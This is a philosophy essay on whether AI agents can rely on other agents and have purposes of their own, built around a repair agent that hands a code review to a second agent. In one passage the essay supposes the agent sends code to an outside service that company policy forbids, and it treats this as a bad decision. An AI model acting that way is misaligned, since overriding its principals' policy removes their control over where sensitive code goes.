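# Can AI Systems Have Purposes and Pragmatic Reasons for Relying on Others?

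## What relying on someone requires

To rely on someone is to take it as settled, for some end, that they will do something, and to plan or act on that basis. A guest who stays late at a party relies on the driver of the last bus because she treats the question of how she will get home as settled. Philosophers developed their theories of reliance with people in mind, but AI systems now pass work to one another, and engineers freely say that one system relies on another, or trusts it. Whether that is literally true depends on what reliance requires. A leading account of when reliance is justified appeals to an end that the relying party has and a good reason to think that relying will serve it, and it is not obvious that software can have either.

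Suppose a company's payments program has started paying some invoices twice, and a manager tells an AI agent to fix it by evening. By early afternoon the agent has found the fault and written a repair. The new code needs a security review before it goes live, because a careless change could let an outsider redirect payments. The agent could do the review itself, but that would take most of its remaining time. Instead, it hands the review to a second AI agent so that it can spend the afternoon testing the repair on old invoices, and it schedules the release for six o'clock. Has it relied on the second agent?

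Both agents run on language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next fragment of text. By predicting repeatedly, it can write an answer, a plan or a page of code. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. When the model produces a command, the surrounding software carries it out, for example by opening a file, running a test or sending a message to another agent, and feeds the result back to the model as more text. This repeats until the task ends.

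### Dependence, belief and trust

A lamp depends causally on the power station. If the station stops, the lamp goes out, but the lamp doesn't take it as settled that the current will keep coming. The repair agent depends in the same way on the data centre where its model runs. It could depend on the reviewer in this way too, if the company's systems sent every change to the reviewer automatically, whatever the agent did. The example looks like reliance because the agent drops a job from its own list on the ground that the reviewer will do it, and sets a release time that makes sense only if the review gets done.

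None of this requires anything of whoever or whatever is relied on. Kelsall (2024), in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, repeats an example from the philosopher Annette Baier in which Immanuel Kant's neighbours told the time by his daily walk and he didn't know it. They relied on him, but they would not have been justified in feeling betrayed if he had come out late one day.

People usually believe that what they rely on will happen, but belief and reliance can each occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* quotes the philosopher Richard Holton for the view that relying on something means planning on it and working around the supposition that it will happen. A person can do that while doubting that it will. The repair agent might also estimate that the reviewer would do an excellent job, but still do the review itself because it has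 the afternoon free. It isn't relying on the reviewer in that case, because none of its plans depend on the estimate.

Most philosophers conclude that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else. Holton imagines a climber who can get to the top of a rock by grabbing a rope or by taking a companion's hand. Giubilini, who applies the case to AI on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, points out that the climber may think the two equally reliable and still have a further reason to take the hand. The climber may be disappointed if the rope gives way, but he will feel let down or betrayed if the companion offers a hand and then makes no effort to pull. Baier held that trust also involves the other person's good will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of counting on someone to behave selfishly, which on Baier's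 view is reliance without trust, even when one is completely confident.

Kelsall disputes a different part of the usual picture, the assumption that trust is a form of reliance. Suppose Sarah needs someone to feed her cat and thinks Tom and Anna are equally willing and competent. She asks Tom because he lives on her street. She relies only on Tom, but it would be odd to say that she doesn't trust Anna. For Kelsall, trusting Anna means having a belief about what Anna would do if Sarah relied on her to keep a commitment. The case is persuasive, though limited. It also shows that we can ask whether the repair agent in the two-agent example relies on the reviewer without first settling on a theory of trust.

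Giubilini doubts that an AI system could itself trust others. When a theorist describes artificial agents as trusting each other because they compute each other's success rates and compare them with a threshold, Giubilini suspects that the word "trust" has changed its meaning. But he is willing to say that such agents need to rely on each other. He treats reliance as what is left of trust without its more demanding conditions, and he does not ask what reliance itself requires.

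### Alonso's account of reliance

Facundo Alonso, a philosopher of action, came to the question of what reliance requires through a dispute about intention. Some philosophers hold that people can intend to do something only if they believe the intention will get it done. Alonso (2017), in *Intending, Settling, and Relying*, finds this too strong. A smoker who has failed to quit before may intend to quit now while seriously doubting that he will succeed. According to Alonso, the smoker needs to rely on his intention working, and this reliance need not involve believing that it will work.

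Alonso classes reliance with belief as a cognitive attitude, and distinguishes both from conative attitudes such as desire. Conative attitudes move an agent towards something, while cognitive attitudes represent the situation in which the agent acts. Suppose another climber, on his way down, wonders whether a piece of rope will bear his weight. Once he relies on the rope's holding, he is disposed to form an intention to descend, work out a route and make particular moves, all on the premise that it will hold. He would be disposed to do the same if he believed that it would hold. Alonso thinks that a belief used in this way gives rise to reliance, because once it guides a plan, it is fair to ask how well it does so.

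In this account, a person always relies on a proposition. To rely on a colleague is to rely on the proposition that she will do a particular thing. The repair agent, if it relies at all, relies on something like the proposition that the reviewer will find any serious flaw and report it before six.

Taking a proposition as settled is different from assigning it a probability. Alonso's *Planning on a Prior Intention* (2020) argues that degrees of confidence alone do not fully explain how people plan. An estimate of ninety per cent, combined with a view of what is at stake, may justify planning on the reviewer's success, but the plan itself takes that success as settled and sets the release for six. Alonso builds on Michael Bratman's theory of planning and also takes from him the contrast with conditional plans. Someone unsure whether he will be in Chicago on Saturday can plan to see the basketball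 game if he is there and to cook at home if he is not. Similarly, a cautious repair agent might plan to release at six if the report has come by five, and otherwise to do a quick review itself. This agent has not taken it as settled that the report will come, but it may still rely on the reviewer for something narrower, that any report that does come is sound. Many sensible working arrangements are probably mixed in this way, so it helps to ask exactly what an agent takes as settled before asking whether it relies on someone.

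Alonso distinguishes belief from reliance mainly by what makes each correct. A belief is correct if it is true. Reliance is correct if it provides what he calls "sensible guidance", that is, if it guides the agent's reasoning in a way that serves the agent's relevant ends and values. Often it can do this only if what the agent relies on is true. The climber wants to get down in one piece, and his reliance serves that end only if the rope really will hold. But a mathematician may assume a proposition she thinks is false in order to refute it by deriving a contradiction. She reasons from her assumption just as the climber does from his, but it doesn't have to be true to serve her end, which is a proof. So reliance can be correct even when what is relied on is false, though its correctness always depends on an end.

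From this standard of correctness Alonso derives conditions for justification. A person is justified in relying on a proposition in some context only if:

1. she has a relevant end in that context;
2. she has good reasons for believing that relying on the proposition is a means to attaining that end;
3. in cases where her reliance will serve the end only if the proposition is true, she lacks sufficient evidence to believe that it is false.

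The third condition does not apply to the mathematician. Alonso also presents it as a working assumption, which he borrows from Crispin Wright.

Alonso gives the example of very much wanting to dance the tango with Maria at a party next Saturday. She says she will think about it, and since he knows she is indecisive, his evidence about what she will decide is neutral. He believes neither that she will dance with him nor that she won't. Alonso argues that he can still rely on her coming to intend to dance with him, and that this reliance may well be justified. Dancing with Maria is an end of his because he cares about it, he lacks sufficient evidence that she will refuse, and he may have good reason to think that planning on her agreement will guide his actions in ways that lead to the dance. Believing that she will agree would not be justified, because belief needs sufficient evidence for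 its truth. An evidential reason favours believing something because it indicates that the thing is true, while a pragmatic reason favours relying on something because doing so would serve an end. Only evidential reasons can justify a belief, but both kinds bear on reliance.

Relying on Maria's agreement is a means to the dance, as the second condition requires, even though it is a toss-up whether she will agree. "Means" therefore has to cover more than steps likely to succeed. Keeping Saturday free and polishing his shoes give him a chance of the dance that he would otherwise throw away, and he loses little if she says no.

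The repair agent, by contrast, could review the code itself, and a mistake might send the company's money to a thief. If its evidence about the reviewer were merely neutral, it would be hard to find good reason to think that handing over the review serves the end at all. So the second condition can require a lot of evidence when the stakes are high, even though the third requires so little. The agent has to assess how well the help would serve its end, which depends on more than the reviewer's skill. An excellent reviewer whose report arrives tomorrow morning is no use to an agent that must finish by evening, and a mediocre one may be good enough for a two-line change.

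Some philosophers would set a stricter evidential condition. *Partial reliance* (2022) takes from Timothy Williamson the norm that it is appropriate to rely on a proposition in practical reasoning if and only if one knows it. The hopeful dancer is a counterexample if Alonso is right about him, but the mathematician is not, because she is not engaged in practical reasoning. On Williamson's norm, the repair agent could properly rely on the reviewer only if it knew that the reviewer would do its part, so a sceptic about machine knowledge could conclude without further argument that the agent never relies properly. But the norm governs whether reliance is proper, not whether it occurs, and the same is true of Alonso's three conditions.

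### Relying badly and not relying at all

Alonso's conditions specify when reliance is justified, but they don't by themselves determine whether something is relying at all. A climber who lowers himself on a visibly frayed rope, with a sound one beside it, has no good reason to think the frayed rope is a safe way down and ample evidence that it isn't. He still relies on it, and his mistake is doing so. Similarly, a repair agent that sent its code to a reviewer with a long record of missed flaws might be relying badly. Showing that AI systems never meet Alonso's conditions would therefore show that their reliance is never justified, but not that they never rely on one another.

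The claim that such systems do not rely requires a further view about what reliance is. Alonso offers one in *What is reliance?* (2014), where his main thesis is that reliance has a "constitutive aim" of sensibly steering what a person thinks and does, given her practical or theoretical ends. A constitutive aim is one that an attitude has simply by being the attitude it is. Many philosophers similarly say that belief aims at truth, meaning that a state with no tendency to track the truth would be a fantasy or a wish. Alonso uses the idea to explain why people typically form and revise their reliance in response to pragmatic considerations, which they do not ordinarily do with their beliefs.

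This gives good support to one requirement on reliance as such, the purpose condition, which requires the relying agent to have an end to which the reliance is relevant. If reliance is by nature an attempt to guide an agent sensibly towards its ends, it is hard to see how a thing with no ends could have the attitude, since there would be nothing to guide it towards.

The constitutive aim of reliance gives much weaker support to the evaluation condition, which requires the relying agent to have good reason to think that relying serves its end. An agent can aim at something foolishly. Belief may aim at truth, but a man who is sure on no evidence that his lottery ticket will win still believes it. Likewise, the climber on the frayed rope relies on it for an end without good reason to think that doing so will serve that end. The constitutive aim seems to support a more modest requirement, that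 a relying agent must be able to take up or drop its reliance according to whether relying would serve its end, even if it sometimes does this badly. The repair agent therefore need not have judged the reviewer well. But if nothing it could learn about the reviewer or the deadline would ever change where it sent the code, it seems to depend on the reviewer only in the way the lamp depends on the power station for current.

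All of this assumes that reliance is an attitude, which Berislav Marušić denies in *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* (2017). If trust were a kind of reliance, he argues, the two should respond to the same sorts of reasons. But we rely on people in light of reasons that show it is worthwhile to rely on them, and we do not trust them in light of reasons that show it is worthwhile to trust them. (Pamela Hieronymi and Paul Faulkner also discuss what reasons can support trust.) He concludes that reliance consists in action, while trust consists in belief held from a participant stance, the stance of someone engaged with another person rather than merely managing or predicting them. Trust can then be the ground on which a person relies, as when Sarah hands Tom her keys because she trusts him.

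Pettit (2004) also treats reliance as a way of acting, but one that requires a belief. He holds that relying on someone to do something is just acting in a way shaped by a more or less confident belief that they will do it. He sees no marked difference between relying on a person in this sense and relying on a bridge, a clock or the weather.

The two approaches disagree about a climber who has settled that the rope will hold and planned his whole descent around it, but is kept at the top by a storm. On Alonso's view, he has been relying on the rope since he began to plan, while on an action view he has not, unless planning itself counts as the action. The action view seems at first easier to apply to AI agents, because nobody has to find a special guiding attitude inside a language model. The repair agent sent the code to the reviewer, turned to other work and scheduled a release, and it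 relied on the reviewer if those were actions of the right kind.

This only partly removes the need for ends, because reliance involves action, and action is usually explained in terms of ends. Water running downhill does not act, and the usual explanation is that an agent, unlike water, does things for the sake of something. Marušić's puzzle also depends on reliance responding to reasons that make it worthwhile, and handing over a review is worthwhile only in relation to something that someone wants done. Pettit's definition is the easiest for machines to meet, since it mentions a belief and an action but not ends. Even so, a critic can ask whether the repair agent really acts or is only the mechanism through which the manager acts.

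### The sceptical argument

The case against AI reliance can now be put in a few lines.

1. To rely on another agent, a thing must have a purpose of its own to which the other's help is relevant.
2. It must also have evaluated that help, so that it has good reason to think that relying would serve the purpose.
3. AI systems lack purposes of their own, or they cannot evaluate help in the required way, or both.
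4. So AI systems do not rely on other agents. They only depend on them, as the lamp depends on the power station.

The argument is valid on a natural reading, and an AI system needs to fail only one of the two conditions in the third premise for the conclusion to follow. Giubilini states the idea behind the first half of that premise when he writes that tools, unlike humans, are just means to our ends. One company built the repair agent and another gave it instructions that morning, so one might say that any end it has belongs to someone else.

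But the words "of its own" in the first premise go beyond what Alonso says. He requires the relying agent to have a relevant end but does not say where that end must come from. People often take on other people's ends, by accepting a job or doing a favour, and then rely on third parties in pursuing them. Anyone who wants to exclude the repair agent therefore needs to explain what having an end involves, in a way that shows why the manager's employees have the ends they take on at work and the manager's software does not. That is a substantial task, and the explanation would vary greatly between rival theories of purpose.

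The frayed rope example shows that the second premise is too strong. A weaker version would require only that the agent be able to adjust its reliance according to whether relying serves the end. The sceptic would then have to defend the stronger third premise that nothing AI agents do counts as adjusting their reliance in this way, because showing that they judge one another poorly would no longer be enough.

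Even if all three premises were true, it also would not follow that the repair agent depends on the reviewer exactly as a lamp depends on a power station. The agent might send the code elsewhere if it learned that the reviewer had crashed twice that day, and no lamp does anything comparable. A careful sceptic will grant this but argue that the manager is the one relying. She relies on the repair agent to fix the program and, through it, on a reviewer she may never have heard of. On this view, if money goes missing at ten past six, the good or bad judgement was hers, or that of the people who built and connected the two agents, and the repair agent made no judgement at all.

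## Purposes given to AI systems by designers and users

The word "purpose" can mean what a thing is for or what an agent acts for, and the two are easy to confuse. A fork has a purpose only in the first sense, because it is for eating but does nothing for the sake of a meal. It would therefore be a mistake to infer that AI agents act for purposes because engineers build them for purposes, since the same reasoning would apply to forks. A sceptic who thinks of the repair agent as a tool, and holds that only the manager is relying, makes the opposite mistake of inferring that the agent's purpose cannot be its own because other people gave it that purpose.

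### What a thing is for

*Kant's Critique of Judgement* defines a purpose as something that exists because an idea of it guided its cause. A watch easily fits this definition because the watchmaker had the idea of a watch, and each wheel is there for the sake of the whole. A tree is a harder case because nobody made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology* explains why Kant thought we must still regard living things as purposes. A tree's leaves depend on the tree for their growth and in turn keep the trunk and roots alive, whereas the parts of a watch don't make or maintain one another. The tree also turns what it takes in into its own substance, repairs some of its own damage and produces more trees.

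Kant calls this kind of organisation inner purposiveness. He contrasts it with outer, or relative, purposiveness, which is a thing's usefulness to living things. For example, rivers are useful to plants because they deposit fertile soil. A fork's purpose is similarly external, since it lies in what the fork does for someone else.

Like the watch, the repair agent lacks inner purposiveness, since technicians replace the disks it runs on and its parts did not produce one another. But inner purposiveness concerns how a thing maintains itself, and lacking it doesn't settle whether the agent acts for an end. A tree has inner purposiveness, yet few people think it acts for ends as a person does. An accountant aims to clear the month's invoices, though this aim plays no part in keeping her body alive. Most of the ends for which people rely on each other are likewise unrelated to self-maintenance.

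The philosopher John Searle argued that functions are always relative to observers. Physics can describe a screwdriver's shape and hardness, but the object is a screwdriver only because people use it or regard it as one. Similarly, biologists discover that hearts pump blood, but in his view, calling this the heart's function adds a judgment that survival and reproduction are worth promoting. If he is right, nobody could find out what the repair agent is for by inspecting the agent alone.

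Daniel Dennett, who disagreed with Searle about minds, illustrates the point with a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. The machine is shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin has the same weight and size. Nothing inside it has changed, but it is now a detector of Panamanian coins, and accepting an American quarter counts as a mistake.

Unlike the drinks machine, the repair agent must take in a new purpose before it can serve it. If the manager decides, without telling anyone, that the agent is now for tidying up the payroll, it goes on mending the payments program. To redirect it, she has to give it a new instruction, which then changes what it does for the rest of the afternoon. Searle could reply that only the electrical events are really in the machine, and that observers interpret them as following an instruction. That may be right, but his notion of function doesn't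 distinguish the agent from a machine whose purpose can change while everything inside it stays the same.

Functions can also set standards for a machine that has no ends. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) try to explain what makes an AI system trustworthy without supposing that it has good will or a good character. They treat trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and derive an AI system's obligations from its functions, which can be of two kinds. Design functions come from what the designers intended, so even an invention that never worked can have one. Etiological functions come from a history of success. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so, which benefited the animals that had them and helps explain why hearts still exist.

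A knife has both a design function and an etiological function, and the two normally match. Simion and Kelp also consider a cancer-diagnosis system whose design leaves it unable to recognise ordinary tumours. The system works exactly as its designers planned, but Simion and Kelp count it as malfunctioning because finding tumours is part of why such systems continue to exist. They say that the etiological function takes priority when the two conflict.

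An engineer who complains that the repair agent should have picked a faster reviewer may therefore be right even if the agent has no purpose of its own. Similarly, a washing machine should spin, but nobody infers from this that it is trying to spin. A sceptic about AI purposes can therefore accept every such functional standard. However, the diagnosis example shows that a system's function may differ from what its designers intended.

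### The argument from derivation

The sceptic's inference about purposes can be set out in two premises and a conclusion.

1. All of an AI system's purposes come from others, such as its developers and users.
2. A purpose that comes from others is not the bearer's own.
3. So an AI system has no purposes of its own.

The first premise is roughly true of the repair agent. The manager supplied the task, and the developer trained the model to carry out tasks that users give it. Nobody told the agent to spend the afternoon testing old invoices or to aim for six o'clock, but a defender of the argument can say that these smaller aims are also the manager's, because the agent worked them out from hers. Etiological functions are harder to fit to the premise, because they come from a history of success and not from another party that has purposes. Still, it seems fair to grant the premise for the sake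 of argument, because the second one is much weaker.

An accounts clerk joins a company that wants to stop paying invoices twice. She had never thought about the problem until her employer told her about it on her first morning. By the afternoon she is working to prevent it, and relying on a colleague in the warehouse to confirm which goods arrived. Although the aim came from her employer, it would be strange to deny that she is pursuing it and relying on the colleague herself.

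A natural reply is that the clerk took on the aim to get something she already wanted, such as her wages, and that the repair agent wants no wages. So perhaps a purpose that comes from others can be the bearer's own only if the bearer adopts it to serve an end it already had. But this can't be required of every purpose. The clerk wants her wages partly to feed her children, and she did not adopt that end to serve an earlier one. The explanation eventually reaches ends that she simply has because of her biology and upbringing. If those are her own, then an end can be one's own without any prior end to justify it.

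A sceptic could say that those basic ends are hers because she cares about them. This is a better objection, but it has little to do with where purposes come from. By this standard, an assigned purpose would be the bearer's own if the bearer cared about it, and a purpose that a machine invented for itself would not be its own if the machine didn't care about it.

Companies are a useful test because they don't work for wages. Suppose two sisters found a ferry company and write in its charter that it exists to connect an island with the mainland. A century later, the sisters are dead and most of the staff work there for the pay. The old boat can no longer make the winter crossing, so the board orders a new one and plans the timetable on the assumption that the shipyard will deliver by October. The purpose of connecting the island explains the order, but it is no longer the sisters' purpose,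 and it may not be the personal purpose of anyone on the board. It seems most plausible that the purpose belongs to the company itself. Nguyen notes in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that even theories on which only agents are proper objects of trust make room for nations and corporations.

The ferry company's purpose came entirely from others, and the company still appears to have it. The board's power to amend the charter can't fully explain this, because the company would still have been running a ferry for the sake of the island if the sisters had forbidden amendments for ever. The sceptic's best response is that a company acts through people who have ends of their own and who take on its aims while serving on the board, whereas the repair agent has no people inside it. So the company is a counterexample to the second premise, if we take talk of company purposes at face value, but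 it doesn't show that something made only of software could have a purpose too.

In Dennett's best-known case, someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century arranges to hibernate in a capsule until the year 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for four hundred years, and the person can't count on distant descendants to provide them. A fixed installation couldn't move if somebody decided to build a road through it. So the person builds the capsule into a giant robot that can find fuel, notice danger and move while its only user is asleep.

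Because the sleeper will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. It will probably meet other robots on similar missions, competing for the same supplies, so it should be built to weigh the risks and benefits of cooperating with them. It will form lesser goals from its main goal. Some of these may take a century to carry out, and some may be foolish. Dennett allows that another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission and serve a different one.

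If the argument from derivation is right, none of these purposes is the robot's own, because they all come from the sleeper. Dennett replies that the same reasoning would apply to us. Natural selection shaped human bodies as what he, following Richard Dawkins, calls "survival machines" for genes. If being built to preserve something else prevents the robot from having purposes of its own, it should prevent us too. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled his astonishment that philosophers had dismissed or ignored this suggestion, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

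The biology alone doesn't settle the matter, even if it is uncontroversial. As Dennett himself pointed out, the sleeper designed the robot deliberately, whereas genes have no intentions. One could therefore narrow the second premise to exclude only purposes that come from another mind. Human purposes would then still be humans' own, because evolution has no purposes to pass on, but the robot's would still belong to the sleeper.

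The narrower premise also fails. Parents may set out to raise a daughter who loves the cello, and succeed. At forty, with both parents dead, she still practises every morning. Her love of the cello is her own, even though her parents deliberately instilled it.

Another way to resist Dennett is to accept his comparison and conclude that neither robots nor people have purposes of their own in the strictest sense. Dennett himself denied that people have original intentionality, a capacity to mean or aim at things that they owe to nothing else. But this conclusion doesn't much help a sceptic about AI. If people lack the purposes that reliance requires, then they don't rely on each other either, and the clerk is no different from the repair agent in this respect.

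The second premise seems plausible because of examples like the fork, where only the person who supplies the purpose has it. The clerk's employer also supplied a purpose, but the clerk then had it too. So the difference between the clerk and the fork must be something other than where the purpose came from.

### Being given a purpose and taking it on

Even people do not adopt a purpose just by being assigned it. Another clerk, given the same task, might hide the duplicate payments in a spreadsheet that nobody reads. The clerk who did adopt the purpose looks for the cause of the errors, turns down work that would get in the way, and tries something else when her first remedy fails.

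Nguyen, drawing on Bratman and Holton, describes how an intention closes a question. A person who has decided where to eat tonight doesn't reconsider whenever her mood shifts a little, though she will if the restaurant catches fire. Adopting a purpose seems to involve treating it the same way, by arranging other things around it and reconsidering it only for a fairly serious reason.

Following an instruction doesn't always amount to adoption in this sense. A lift goes to the fourth floor when someone presses the button, but if the doors jam, it doesn't look for another way to get the passenger there. The repair agent, by contrast, writes another repair if the first one fails its test. The manager's instruction normally stays in the text that the model receives at each step, so it still shapes what the agent does hours later. But if software trimmed the instruction from that text, the agent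 could lose its purpose halfway through the job.

A critic may say that adopting a purpose requires more, such as the ability to refuse it. Developers train many models to decline certain requests, though the critic will answer that those refusals are the developer's too. But armies train soldiers to refuse unlawful orders, and a soldier who does so is still the one refusing. A more important difference between the repair agent and most people is that the agent would have accepted almost any ordinary job that morning and worked on it just as diligently. A person that pliable would seem to have had few purposes of her own before anyone spoke to her, but it wouldn't follow that she lacked the purpose she was now pursuing.

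So the repair agent can adopt the manager's purpose in the modest sense of organising its work around it. In a more demanding sense, adopting a purpose means seeing something in it worth pursuing, and nothing about the afternoon's work shows that the agent does that. Alonso requires a relevant end, and his hopeful dancer has one because he cares about the dance. How far the repair agent meets this requirement depends on whether caring is essential to having an end or only the usual way people come to have one.

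### Whose reliance it is

When the repair agent hands over the review, the one relying could be the manager, the developer or the agent, or more than one of them. The manager certainly relies on something, since she takes it as settled that the program will work by evening and may have promised this to the finance director. But on Alonso's account a person relies on a particular proposition, and the manager has no view about whether a certain reviewer will report before six.

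Nguyen uses "rely" more broadly. A patient who relies on her doctor's word thereby relies on the researchers whose papers the doctor has read, the statisticians behind their methods, and the engineers who built their instruments. In this sense, the manager does rely on the reviewer. In Alonso's sense, most of the chain is only causal dependence, because the patient has no attitude towards the statisticians. Neither sense helps the sceptic much, because the doctor relies on the researchers whether or not the patient does too.

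The developer's role depends on how the agent came to use this reviewer. If the developer wrote a rule that sends all new code to the reviewer, the developer judged it good enough, and the agent merely passes the code along. If the developer instead trained the agent to find suitable help, the developer relied on the agent to choose well and may know nothing about the reviewer.

To show that the agent is not relying at all, the sceptic has to argue that it is part of somebody else's agency, and Nguyen explains in detail how a thing can become part of someone's agency. He describes a form of trust that consists in not questioning whether something will do its job. An experienced climber doesn't think about the rope, which frees her to think about the climb. Nguyen holds that we use this attitude to integrate outside things into our own thought and action, so that they work for us much as memory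 does. He follows his phone's calendar without checking it, and when a tool like this fails he may feel betrayed, as people do when their memory fails.

If the repair agent is integrated into the manager's agency like this, the manager seems to be relying on the reviewer through the agent, rather than the agent relying on the reviewer itself. Similarly, the person who uses a calendar app, not the app, relies on the company that keeps its servers running.

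But integration depends on the manager's attitude. If she is nervous and reads the agent's log every ten minutes, she is constantly questioning the agent, so on Nguyen's account she has not integrated it. Yet the agent may be doing exactly what it would have done if she had not checked. The manager's nervousness can hardly determine whether the agent relies on the reviewer.

Nguyen also thinks that people integrate each other. He and his wife keep a shared shopping list, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it without question. Her entries go straight into his practical reasoning, but she is still an agent. If she leaves eggs off because a neighbour has promised some, she is relying on the neighbour. So even complete integration of the repair agent would leave open whether it also relies on others. Nguyen tentatively suggests that we don't try to integrate things like the weather because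 they so plainly have some agency of their own. An agent that picks its own helpers might come to seem that way too.

If the agent picks a helper that the manager neither chose nor foresaw, that is some evidence that the reliance is the agent's, and the evidence is stronger if she would have forbidden the choice. Suppose the internal reviewing service is slow, so the repair agent sends the code to an outside service that company policy rules out. If the agent were only a channel for the manager's reliance, she would be relying on a service she would never have agreed to use. The sceptic can call this a malfunction, and by Simion and Kelp's standards it may be one, but it still looks more like a bad decision about which service to use than like a broken part.

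However, making an unforeseen choice is neither sufficient nor necessary for relying on someone. A program that assigns reviewers by drawing lots makes choices that nobody foresaw, but it relies on no one. And if the manager had named the reviewer herself, the agent could still have planned its afternoon around the report, just as a clerk can rely on a colleague whom her employer picked.

A better test is whose plans would have to change if the help fell through. If the reviewer crashes at three o'clock, the manager's plans stay the same, because she knows nothing about it. The agent, which had planned on the review happening, has to find another reviewer, do the work itself or move the release. This test also separates reliance from blame. The company may well hold the manager or the developer answerable for missing money, just as employers often answer for their employees' mistakes. But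 an employee who mistakenly relies on the wrong person is still the one relying on that person, even when the employer has to answer for it.

Some unlikely systems pass even this test. When a line fails, a network router sends traffic along another path that no engineer chose or foresaw, yet few people would say that the router had been relying on the first line. Both the router and the repair agent got their purposes from someone else, so if only one of them relies, the difference must lie in how each is directed towards its purpose.

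## Purpose as goal-directed behaviour

When a line fails, the router sends its traffic another way, and when a repair fails its test, the repair agent writes another. According to one tradition, having a purpose consists in making this sort of correction, whatever the system is made of. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the tradition to a wartime attempt by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then wrote a short essay on purpose that helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

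### Feedback from the goal

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classify behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs, leaving aside its inner structure. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They admit that this definition is vague and use negative feedback to make it more precise. In negative feedback, the difference between an object's current state and its goal controls what the object does next, in a way that tends to reduce the difference.

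A thermostat is the simplest example, though it does not appear in their essay. Suppose someone sets one to 20 degrees in a room at 17. The sensor's reading is below the setting, so the thermostat switches the boiler on. The radiators warm the room until the reading reaches 20, and the thermostat switches the boiler off. The room then loses heat through the walls until the reading falls far enough for the thermostat to switch the boiler on again. If somebody opens a window, the boiler runs for longer. The thermostat has no information about windows, but it doesn't need any, because whatever cools the room also lowers the reading.

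Their own example is a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. Imagine one that steers by sound, using a microphone on each side of its nose. When the ship's propellers are louder on the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left, then straightens once the two sides match. If the ship changes course, the sides stop matching and the rudder moves again. If the torpedo overshoots badly, the stronger signal from the other side makes it overshoot even further that way, and it swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing increasingly as they lift a glass of water, spilling it before it reaches the mouth.

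They did not think all machines are purposeful. Engineers design a clock for a purpose, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A soldier may use a gun for a purpose, but he can just as well fire it at random. But the torpedo is "intrinsically purposeful". Feedback is meant to distinguish the purpose a thing serves from the goal that guides its own behaviour. The account also allows for degrees of sophistication. An amoeba merely follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. The repair agent acts more like the cat when it schedules a release for six because it expects a report.

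### Persistence and plasticity

Later writers looked for criteria that depended less on interpretation and did not require any particular mechanism. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite emphasised plasticity, the ability to reach the same result from many starting points or by different routes. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, added persistence, the ability to return to course after a disturbance. The torpedo has plasticity because it can hit the ship from the north or the south, and persistence because it corrects its course after a current has pushed it aside.

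Both criteria concern what would have happened in other circumstances. A homing torpedo fired from the perfect spot at a ship that holds its course may travel in a straight line, as an ordinary torpedo would, but the homing torpedo would have turned if the ship had. Gerd Sommerhoff, a theorist of biology, made this the core of his account. He held that behaviour is directed at a result if it would have changed to suit different circumstances, within some range, so that the result still followed.

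A marble in a bowl looks like a counterexample. It settles at the bottom wherever someone drops it and rolls back after a nudge, but few people would say it is trying to get there. Nagel responded by requiring that the disturbance and the response be independent of each other. A heated room meets this requirement because someone can disconnect the boiler and leave the room cold with nothing responding. For a marble of a given weight in a given bowl, the displacement determines the force that brings it back, so the requirement excludes it. However, how independent two factors are can depend on how finely one describes the system.

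These criteria can also be met to different degrees. A lift that doesn't try another route when its doors jam has very little plasticity. A thermostat can correct for many kinds of disturbance, but only in one way. The repair agent has more plasticity because it can write a second repair, search the logs for the cause of a failure, or ask the manager which invoices she paid twice.

### Things with no purpose, and things that don't exist

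The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the original definition covers things that have no purpose, because almost any process ends with one object in a definite relation to another. A boulder that rolls downhill and stops against a barn has reached a final condition correlated with the barn, and a clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve has reached one correlated with the new year. Taylor suspected that people can distinguish a machine's goal from the other results of its behaviour only by tacitly relying on human purposes.

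Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Their best example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, is a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether the driver is a human or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls. An observer who knows nothing about what the car's builder wanted can still find out that the car turns whenever the man does. The feedback requirement does exclude the boulder, which would not have swerved if the barn had stood elsewhere.

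Taylor himself held that purposive behaviour arises from a desire for something and a belief about how to get it, either of which may be unconscious. The human driver has both. Whether the automatic car has them depends on what desires and beliefs are, which nobody can discover by watching how the cars move. So the example shows at most that the two cars move alike, and Taylor could take this as a reason not to define purpose by movement alone.

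The original account has more trouble with goals that do not exist. Israel Scheffler, another philosopher, gives the example of a cat crouching at a mousehole with no mouse in it. The cat is surely after a mouse, but Rosenblueth and colleagues say that reaching a goal requires signals from it, and an absent mouse sends none. The repair agent could be in the same position if a supplier billed the company twice by mistake. The payments program may then have no fault, and the agent will spend the morning looking for one.

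One reply is that a goal is a state to bring about, not an object that must already exist. A thermostat connected to a broken boiler still works towards 20 degrees, even if the room never gets there, because it compares its reading with an internal setting. Another reply is that the cat would pounce if a mouse appeared. Both replies seem right, but they change the account, because the ship guided the torpedo, whereas something in the cat, such as an expectation formed by earlier mice, must be keeping it at the hole. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already proposed a similar view, provisionally defining purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with what the agent expects. If purposes depend on inner settings or expectations, observing only inputs and outputs, as Rosenblueth and colleagues had proposed, is not enough to establish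 them.

### Which result is the goal?

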